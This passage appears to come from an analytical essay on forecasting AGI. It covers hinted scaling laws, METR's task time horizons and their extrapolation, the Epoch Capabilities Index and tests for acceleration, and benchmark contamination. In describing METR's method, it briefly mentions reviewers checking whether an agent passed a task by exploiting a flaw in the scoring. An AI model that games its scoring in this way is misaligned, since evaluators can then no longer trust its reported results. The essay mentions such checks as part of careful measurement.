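Scores rose smoothly as the hints got stronger, and a stronger hint had much the same effect as a larger model. van Adrichem and colleagues could therefore fit one formula to both:

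score = low + (high − low) / (1 + e^−(aC + bH + c))

C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the strength of the hint, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The full formula also includes a minimum score, which represents the flat part of the curve. The ratio of b to a gives the rate at which hints substitute for compute. Results from small models given strong hints show how steep the curve is, and setting H to zero then gives a forecast for a larger model without hints.

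The main test used Delphi, a series of open models that differ mainly in scale. Without hints, models below 10^22 operations solved at most 2% of the GSM8K problems, which leaves almost no trend for an ordinary scaling law to fit. Van Adrichem and colleagues used only models with up to 10^20 operations and the third kind of hint to forecast the score of a model with 1,000 times as much compute. Their forecast was within 3 points of the actual score, 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10^22 operations barely improved it.

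They also tried the first two kinds of hint on families of finished models, using AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. In one case, an ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the largest would score nearly 100% on AIME. It scored 12%, and the forecast with hints was off by 3 points. Across all the families and tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

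This is probably the best answer so far to the claim that sudden abilities are unpredictable in principle, but it has important limits. Delphi was the only true scaling series available, and the target model already existed when its score was predicted. The error also depended heavily on random variation between training runs. On Delphi, it averaged 3.3 points when several runs of each small model were averaged, but 10.2 points with only the original runs. The method also needs a worked solution to each problem, which is easy to supply for school mathematics and much harder for running a company or settling an open scientific question.

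### Why the results conflict

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how each score changed as loss fell. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores fell as models got better at predicting text, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend.

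Part of the conflict comes from the choice of tasks. Krajewski and colleagues used twelve popular benchmarks and left out models near chance, so they mostly studied tasks that the models had already begun to learn. The 46 tasks included many that small models had barely begun to learn. An average error of 2 points on the first group is therefore compatible with unpredictable results on the second.

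Small differences in how researchers set up their studies also matter. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another. The first study offered fewer answer choices, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models were too similar in loss, while a study with a wider range of models found one.

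The training data can change the result even more. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on general web text, without the extra code and mathematics in their main mixture, scores on programming and mathematics fell to chance, though scores on general questions still followed the formula. Predicting from loss doesn't remove the problem, because the result can also depend on which text is used to measure loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of web text and found that one looked better for a reading test when they measured loss on web text, while the other looked better when they measured it on computer code.

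Some of the irregularity may come from how researchers run their experiments. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. The researchers could not find a reliable scaling law for loss when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, but they found an accurate one with 256. Predictions of test scores have the same problem. The paper also relies on evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities, but only if they were trained on the same data. Companies keep changing their training data, so this condition rarely holds between one generation of commercial models and the next.

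A more flexible method can handle some of these differences. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict language models' scores on 66 tasks. Given the first 20% of a training run, the network predicted scores for the rest with an average error of 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-curve. It was more accurate partly because it used the probabilities of individual tokens, which contain information that the average loss leaves out. The standard curve's error was about four times as large on unfamiliar families of models as on familiar ones. This is a concern for long-range forecasts, because future models will also be unfamiliar.

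### How far ahead the predictions reach

Scores on many ordinary benchmarks follow regular curves when researchers keep the data and the training method the same, so Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that abilities follow no law now looks too strong. Krajewski and colleagues predicted such scores across a 6.7-fold increase in compute, which is about 14 months of growth if compute grows fivefold a year. The best forecast with hints covered a 1,000-fold increase, or a little over four years at that rate.

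But these forecasts, like the scaling laws for loss, assume an unchanged method. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how much changes of method matter, using several thousand open, post-trained models. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated a score that 98% of models would not exceed, then checked whether later models stayed below it. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below the limit was within two percentage points of 98%. On hard mathematics, the limit kept rising, as newer models scored higher with the same pre-training compute. The periods they compared were only a few months apart, and they avoided extrapolating to larger amounts of compute. A forecaster looking several years ahead has to predict over a longer period and also extrapolate to more compute.

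The models in these experiments are also small. Even the Delphi model trained with 10^23 operations used less than a thousandth of the compute of the largest training runs in 2025. Companies may predict the performance of their own large models more accurately, but published experiments can't show that the same accuracy holds at that scale. Researchers have also done little work on the harder tests. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that earlier methods had not been tried on reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. The hinted forecasts for AIME and Humanity's Last Exam have since begun to fill that gap.

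Predicting AGI differs from predicting a score on GSM8K. In the experiments, researchers know every question, have an answer key and choose the score to predict. AGI covers most cognitive work. Much of that work has no answer key and consists of long jobs whose steps nobody has listed, so a forecaster can't calculate how reliable each step must be. Even an accurate forecast of every score on today's benchmarks wouldn't show whether an AI could do a job that none of them includes.

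## The length of tasks AI can complete, and its extrapolation

METR places AI agents on a scale of human working time, because researchers can time a long job even if nobody has listed its steps. An agent's time horizon is the task length, in human expert time, at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. Forecasters can extend the trend in time horizons to a working week or month, which sounds much more like a job than a test score does. Partly for that reason, several of the best-known AGI forecasts rely on METR's chart.

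### From timed tasks to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it works:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of two hours and eight hours give a length of four hours. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length.
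3. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. Reviewers check whether the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the logarithm of task length, and reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve is logistic, meaning S-shaped, and its formula can be written as:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

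P is the agent's chance of success on a task of length t. The constant h is the 50% time horizon, since P equals one half when t = h, and β sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. The agent succeeds with probability p on tasks of length h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), so its 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, which makes β about 0.6. These two constants determine the whole curve:

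| Task length for a human expert | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |
| 167 hours | 17% |

None of METR's tasks at the time was longer than 30 hours, so the last two rows of the table are extrapolations. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% divides the horizon by ten. At 99%, the formula gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, but that figure is unreliable because METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure it.

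The horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work unsupervised. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean it has a 50% chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

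METR's human times come from professionals who start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would often be faster, so a 12-hour horizon corresponds to less than 12 hours of an experienced employee's work.

### The doubling time

METR estimates the growth rate by plotting the horizons of record-setting models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fitting a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

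In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and measured 14 models again. The doubling time depends heavily on where the fit starts:

| Period | Doubling time with the new tasks | With the old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 165 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 109 days |

The figure for the new tasks since 2019 uses old estimates for the earliest models. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days.

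Growth has sped up on both sets of tasks, but the choice of tasks accounts for some of the difference between the columns. With the new tasks, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Raising the estimates for recent models and lowering those for older ones makes the trend line steeper, though the models hadn't changed.

A tenfold increase in time horizon is also easier for AI to achieve at some task lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even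 though both are tenfold gains on METR's chart.

This may explain some of the speed-up. With the new tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in early 2025, so models crossed most of the easy stretch in less than a year. But it can't explain the later growth, which all took place above the easy stretch. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon went from one hour to 12 in a little under a year, doubling about every 100 days.

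### Extrapolating to a month of work

The calculation itself is short. The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the target length divided by the starting length. A working month is about 167 hours (a 2,000-hour year divided by twelve). Going from 12 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/12), or about 3.8 doublings, counted from February 2026:

| Doubling time | 50% success, from 12 hours | 50% success, from 7.8 hours | 80% success, from 1 hour 10 minutes |
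|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | March 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | September 2027 | August 2028 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | June 2028 | December 2029 |

METR rounds 196 days up to seven months. If each doubling takes a full seven months, extrapolating from 12 hours puts the date for 50% success in spring 2028 instead of February 2028.

Reasonable alternative curves lowered METR's estimate by as much as 35%, which gives the starting value of 7.8 hours. Using this lower value delays the forecast based on a 131-day doubling time by less than three months. Lengthening the doubling time to 196 days delays it by eight months, so the growth rate affects the forecast more than METR's choice of curve does.

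The starting value is more uncertain than that, however. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it would reach one month between July 2026 and November 2027, depending on where in this interval it starts. That range is slightly wider than the one from varying the growth rate in the table.

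Requiring 80% success delays the 131-day forecast by more than a year. No reliability threshold is obviously correct. A company that can cheaply check finished work may accept an agent that succeeds half the time, while one that can't check may find 80% too low.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, has made this kind of forecast publicly. In mid-January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, she guessed 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40. Three weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 came out, with a horizon of 12 hours. In March, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

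METR's own forecasts cover shorter periods. In its risk assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR extended the trends only six months ahead. At 131 days per doubling, that is about 1.4 doublings, compared with the 3.8 needed to reach tasks that take a person a working month.

### Too few long tasks

Most of the problems with METR's measurements are worst for the longest tasks, which is where forecasters start their extrapolations. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. People had completed five of those under timed conditions, and METR's researchers estimated the length of the other 26.

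Measurements of how long tasks take humans are rough, whether the tasks are timed or their lengths are estimated. In an early 2026 analysis of its method, METR found that about 80% of individual human times were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. With errors this large, the tasks that look longest are often ones whose length was overestimated. One attempt to correct for this lowered the time horizons of the best models by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

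The shape of the curve causes another, stranger problem. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, and a logistic curve can only accommodate such failures by becoming shallower, which pushes up the 50% horizon. METR tried changing the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This imaginary model was strictly better than the real one, and yet its 50% horizon came out at 9 hours instead of 12. (Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.)

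A few tasks can also change the result. About 15% of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them. Without those tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on the public machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR thinks the high scores were legitimate. For most other models, removing the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10%.

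METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and its confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction. Until March 2026, its fitting procedure also mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Errors in the human task times affect the estimated growth rate less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published in November 2026 by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, repeated the calculation while allowing for uncertainty in those times. A plausible systematic error could multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task really takes humans twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same.

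The slope would change if the error grew with task length. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger professionals, who would finish them faster than a typical expert. If it did, METR has understated the length of the long tasks and the real trend is steeper. If METR has instead overestimated the length of the longest tasks, the real trend is less steep. So few long tasks have been timed that it's hard to say which error is larger.

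By spring 2026 the test was nearly too easy to measure the best models. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The journalist Lee (2026) had already suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete.

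### The update of November 2026

METR responded with a new set of tests, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update focuses on abilities that matter for AI research and development. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

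On tasks with checkable answers, the length of task that AI could complete continued to grow exponentially, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites these figures from the news site The Information.

If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew by about 1.7 doublings between February and November, from 12 hours to 40. It would have reached 40 hours in September 2026 if it had doubled every 131 days, and in January 2027 if it had doubled every 196 days. The November result is therefore closer to the faster trend, although the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from November, it will reach a working month in about July 2027, close to the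 earlier forecast of June.

A 40-hour horizon is also at the top of the range Cotra gave in January and well below her revised guess of more than 100 hours, which she made in March just after a surprising result. The simple trend with a faster doubling time came closer than the March guess. But she was guessing about the old kind of task, which METR could no longer measure at that length.

Models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. In one test, METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who is sceptical about scaling, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by the results and welcomed the more creative tests.

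Reinforcement learning probably explains the gap, because it is easiest to apply when a program can check the answer. Developers cannot quickly score the choice of a research direction, for example, because its value may take years to become clear. If this explanation is right, a trend measured on checkable tasks covers the work for which training is most effective, and extrapolating it does not predict when AI will be able to do other work.

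METR has found similar exponential growth in several other fields, though from very different starting levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the gap were a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings, the weakest field would be about three and a half years behind the strongest, assuming both doubled every 131 days. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is already large in AI research itself. He finds that, at 80% success, extrapolated METR horizons are more than 30 times as long as those OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work.

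METR's other recent work also relies less on a single number. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2, a more capable model than those in the spring measurements, and judged it a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on checkable tasks. It based this judgement mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic. The judgement may well be sound, but forecasters can't plot it as the next point on a curve.

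### Does growth have to outpace an exponential?

Some forecasters expect the doubling time to shrink. One argument is that it must if AGI is ever going to exist. Given enough time, a human expert can finish a task of any length, so an AI that matches human experts would have an infinite time horizon. By this reasoning, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential, because an exponential curve never becomes infinite.

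This argument fails because of how METR measures human performance. METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts only, and on some tasks nobody succeeded. An AI with the same abilities as METR's professionals would also fail sometimes. If its success rate fell below half for tasks longer than, say, 200 hours, its 50% horizon would be 200 hours. An exponential trend can reach that horizon, or any other finite one, without its doubling time shrinking.

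Cotra has a better argument, which is that longer tasks are easier to divide. Fixing one bug may take an hour, and several people can't sensibly share that work because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A month of software work is easier to split up, and a project that takes years almost has to be split up. An AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer projects by dividing them into parts, with some agents planning and others carrying out the plans. The length of tasks AI can complete could then rise sharply without any further improvement in the underlying model.

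Cotra doubts that splitting long projects into shorter tasks will fully work. Dividing a six-month project so that nobody working on it needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. Her argument also creates a problem for METR's measure, which doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task because people could do them in parallel. If most year-long projects are collections of shorter tasks, a year-long horizon means less than it appears to. One of her colleagues has proposed instead measuring tasks by the calendar time a large team would need.

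Another reason to expect acceleration is that AI now helps with AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) discusses METR's investigation of Anthropic and concludes that the company's progress has already sped up dramatically. If each improvement in AI speeds up the next, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. This forecast depends mostly on the speedups repeating, because a single speedup would make the exponential steeper but would not make growth faster than exponential.

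The measured horizons don't settle whether growth is exponential or faster. In 2025, METR compared an exponential with a straight line and with a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date, and the exponential fit much better. Growth then sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. This could be the start of a continuing acceleration, or a single change of pace as developers scaled up reinforcement learning from almost nothing. A single change would fit Ord's estimate that developers can't afford to repeat that increase. The doubling time reported in November, 3.6 months or about 110 days, is between the earlier figures of 131 days since 2023 and 89 since 2024, so it doesn't clearly show that doublings are still getting shorter.

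At least one forecast of accelerating growth has already proved too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario that AI Futures published in 2025, included a curve in which the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of that year. GPT-5, released that August, had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as users pointed out in tdo's LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025). The following February, Claude Opus 4.6's was still only a little over an hour. These results count against that curve, though a slower acceleration could still fit the data.

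Near-term forecasts depend little on whether the doubling time stays constant or shrinks. Suppose that the first doubling after February 2026 takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches a working month in April 2027, only about two months earlier than with steady doublings. But infinitely many doublings would fit into 131/0.1 = 1,310 days, so the formula gives an infinite horizon in September 2029. If each doubling takes 20% less time, that date moves to November 2027. METR's data can't yet confirm or rule out either rate, and this small difference in the assumption changes the date by almost two years.

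## Combining many benchmarks into one index, and tests for acceleration

METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks and are expensive to measure. Ordinary benchmark scores are plentiful and cover more subjects, but a single benchmark is poor for tracking long-term progress because it separates models only while they get some questions right and others wrong. GPT-2 was much better than the original GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath. On WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right. Many benchmarks go from too hard to saturated within a few years, and some within months.

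*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the short trend lines of many benchmarks into one longer trend. It does this with a capability index, a single number for each model estimated from its scores on many benchmarks. Epoch AI, where most of the team worked, publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### How the index works

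The method is adapted from item response theory, which testers use to estimate people's ability from the questions they get right and how hard those questions are. In the index, each model has an ability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. The formula is another logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's ability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. Suppose both models take two imaginary benchmarks, each with a slope of 3:

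| | Easy benchmark (difficulty 1.0) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (ability 1.60) | 86% | 6% |
| GPT-5 (ability 2.65) | 99% | 61% |

GPT-5 scores slightly higher than GPT-4 on the easy benchmark and about ten times as high on the hard one, even though the difference in ability is 1.05 units in both cases.

In practice, researchers use the scores to estimate the abilities and difficulties. If they know the slopes, GPT-4's score of 86% puts its ability 0.6 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty, and its 6% puts it 0.9 units below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 1.5 units harder. Because GPT-4 was tested on both, researchers can compare a model tested only on the easy benchmark with one tested only on the hard one. If enough models are tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, a computer can estimate all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together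 by searching for the values that best reproduce the scores.

Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one index. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. The paper sets WinoGrande's difficulty to zero, while Epoch AI's public index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

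The formula uses neither dates nor training compute, yet the abilities of record-setting models rise in roughly a straight line over time. A single number for each model predicts most benchmark scores fairly well, but it misses some specialisation. For example, Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

The team also checked whether companies had inflated the trend by training for well-known tests. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading companies had publicised than on others, which is less than three months of progress at the recent rate. The difference could easily be due to chance.

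### A projection to 2028

Since 2023, record-setting models have gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A year's gain is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues extended this linear trend for three years and projected a score of about 4.4 by October 2028.

A score of 4.4 doesn't mean much on its own, so they converted it into a time horizon. Across models with both measurements, the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizon, and the best-fitting conversion was:

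time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

They report a projected horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30. These appear to be calendar weeks, because the formula gives about 2,800 hours for a score of 4.5, which they use elsewhere for the same projection. That is 17 weeks around the clock, or about 70 weeks at 40 hours each, so reading the figure as 17 ordinary working weeks would understate the forecast by a factor of about four.

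Ho and colleagues call the projection naive because it leaves out whatever drives the trend, such as growth in compute and AI's own contribution to research. The projection also depends on the starting date. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, growth fell to 0.42 units a year and the projected score to about 3.8. By the same conversion, this seemingly modest drop in the score reduces the corresponding time from 70 working weeks to five, or about 210 hours.

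### The speed-up of 2024

Growth in the index may have accelerated once already. When Ho and colleagues allowed for one change of slope, the best fit put it in April 2024, with growth rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This is weak evidence on its own, because when they ran the same procedure on artificial data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more careful test. It uses four measures of progress:

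- The Epoch Capabilities Index.
- The logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon.
- An index built from several mathematics tests.
- An index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. Three were made of straight lines: a single line, a line that could bend once, and a pair of lines for reasoning models and other models. The other five curved upwards, ranging from a nearly straight line to a hyperbola. A flexible curve can fit old data well, so Epoch AI tested each curve on later data. It fitted the curve to the early models, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process.

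Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump, and their line then rose two to three times as steeply as the line for other models. Several of the upward curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate. Six months is also too short to distinguish between curves that would give very different dates for AGI.

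The earlier estimate of April 2024 doesn't fit this explanation well, since OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning models until September. The fitting method may have placed the date too early, because a line that can bend but not jump has to steepen early to reach the higher scores that follow. Epoch AI also warns that "reasoning model" is a loose label for several changes made within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more computation while answering.

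The exception was WeirdML, where a single straight line fitted best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent training on working under such limits. But only about a year of WeirdML data came from before reasoning models, so a change of slope would have been hard to detect.

The three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. They don't show that progress sped up in other kinds of work.

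### What the old line would have missed

Forecasters could not have estimated a trend for reasoning models before any existed. In an update using data from September 2026, Epoch AI estimates progress at about 6 points a year for other models and 14 for reasoning models. Extending the trend for non-reasoning models to June 2026 gives a score of about 144. Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162, which that trend would not reach until spring 2029, almost three years later.

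Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024, just as the method changed, would have been only slightly too low over the following year, so the mistake would have been hard to notice at first.

The newer line could fail in the same way. It will be too steep if developers can't keep scaling up reinforcement learning, as Ord's estimates suggest, and too shallow if someone finds a better method. Epoch AI extended the line to predict that a record-setting model in mid-November 2026 would score about 168 points, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, about five months ahead of the line and at the top of the interval (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

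One model is too little to establish another acceleration, and the comparison is slightly rough because Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index as new scores arrive. (METR's investigation of Anthropic relied partly on the company's own version of the index, according to the website Globaia.)

### Whether the units are equal

These comparisons of slopes assume that a point on the index represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has this property. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase in temperature as going from 20°C to 30°C, but test scores don't work that way. Someone who gets six out of ten on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but few people would say 50% better. If the units aren't equal, whether progress is "exponential" or "slowing" depends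 on the choice of scale.

The two best-known charts illustrate his point. The best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen linearly, while their time horizons have grown exponentially. The charts cover mostly the same models, and the conversion formula converts one trend into the other. If hours were the right unit of ability, the increase in time horizon from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (from 293 to 719 minutes) would be a larger advance than all the progress from the invention of the computer to Opus 4.5.

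Lewis finds that hard to believe. He suggests that the exponential comes from the human completion times METR measured, because the time a person needs rises exponentially as a task gets harder. If he is right, ability grows roughly with the logarithm of the horizon.

The index has no natural unit either, because its formula determines how much each gain counts. With the logistic curve, going from 85% to 95% on a benchmark counts three times as much as going from 50% to 60%. Ho and colleagues also tried a formula that counts those two gains equally, and it fitted the scores just as well. Lewis concedes that this choice makes little difference to the overall picture. Even replacing each model's score with its rank produces a similar chart.

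His more serious objection is that the tests changed along with the models. Many new benchmarks were released from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the same skills developers were training models in. As these benchmarks make up more of the index, it increasingly measures those skills, and models that are good at them appear to gain general ability faster. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, so they separate models more sharply.

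Something similar may have happened to METR's chart. METR combined very short tasks with longer ones that need many correct steps, and all-or-nothing scoring magnifies small improvements on the longer ones. Progress sped up at about the time models had mastered the short tasks. If Lewis is right, the index and the time horizon aren't independent evidence of acceleration, because both shifted from easier tests to reasoning tests at around the same time.

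He acknowledges that this is far from proven. Slopes would also be steeper if newer benchmarks simply distinguished more sharply between models and the formula had correctly allowed for that. The obvious check is to measure the trend again on a fixed set of tests that covers both periods. But few tests can distinguish between the models of 2023 and also between those of 2026, which is why Epoch AI needed an index.

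### What survives a change of scale

Some findings hold even if a point doesn't represent the same gain everywhere on the scale. OpenAI's o1 scored 143 in December 2024, while GPT-4.5, a larger model released two months later without the new training, scored 138. Stretching or compressing parts of the scale wouldn't change their order. The one-off jump is therefore better supported than the steeper slope that followed, though it still depends on which tests are in the index.

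The conversion also preserves dates, which matter most to forecasters. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, a straight line rising 0.55 units a year reaches a score of 3.5 in about February 2027. The conversion formula turns 3.5 into 69 hours, and the matching exponential reaches 69 hours on the same day. A forecaster can therefore use either chart without deciding which one shows "true" ability.

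The scale does affect which curve looks natural to extend. The best reply to Lewis on this point is that forecasters can choose the scale and curve that have best predicted new data, as Epoch AI did. A scale can be useful for forecasting even if its units have no deeper meaning, as long as the mix of tests doesn't change too much.

Epoch AI thinks that models began to improve faster at mathematics and programming in 2024, while Lewis thinks the index may have begun to give those skills more weight. Neither explanation gives forecasters reason to expect faster progress in other kinds of work.

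Lewis's objection is strongest at the last step of an AGI forecast, choosing the score that counts as human-level. Testing people wouldn't easily settle what that score should be. The index works because language models resemble one another, so a benchmark that is hard for one is usually hard for the rest, but people find different things hard than models do. A person might rank above every model on one set of benchmarks and below most models on another, so the date when the line reaches "human level" would depend on which benchmarks went into the index.

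## Whether benchmark scores measure general ability and useful work

Marking a human level on a chart of benchmark scores makes sense only if the scores track the abilities that AGI needs. They may not, because a model may have seen the answers during training, its developer may have trained it for that kind of test, or the test may cover something narrower than its name suggests. A model can also do well on a sound test and still be of limited use at work.

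### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data. The clearest case is SWE-bench Verified, which was for a while the standard test of AI programming. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, for the reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

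The benchmark has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model gets a description of a real bug or missing feature and the code as it was before programmers fixed it. The model's solution must pass a set of hidden tests. The original fixes are public, so they easily end up in training data.

OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized about each task. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or descriptions in exact detail. For one task, Gemini gave the fix down to the line numbers when prompted with only the task ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning identified roughly which version of the software had introduced the setting.

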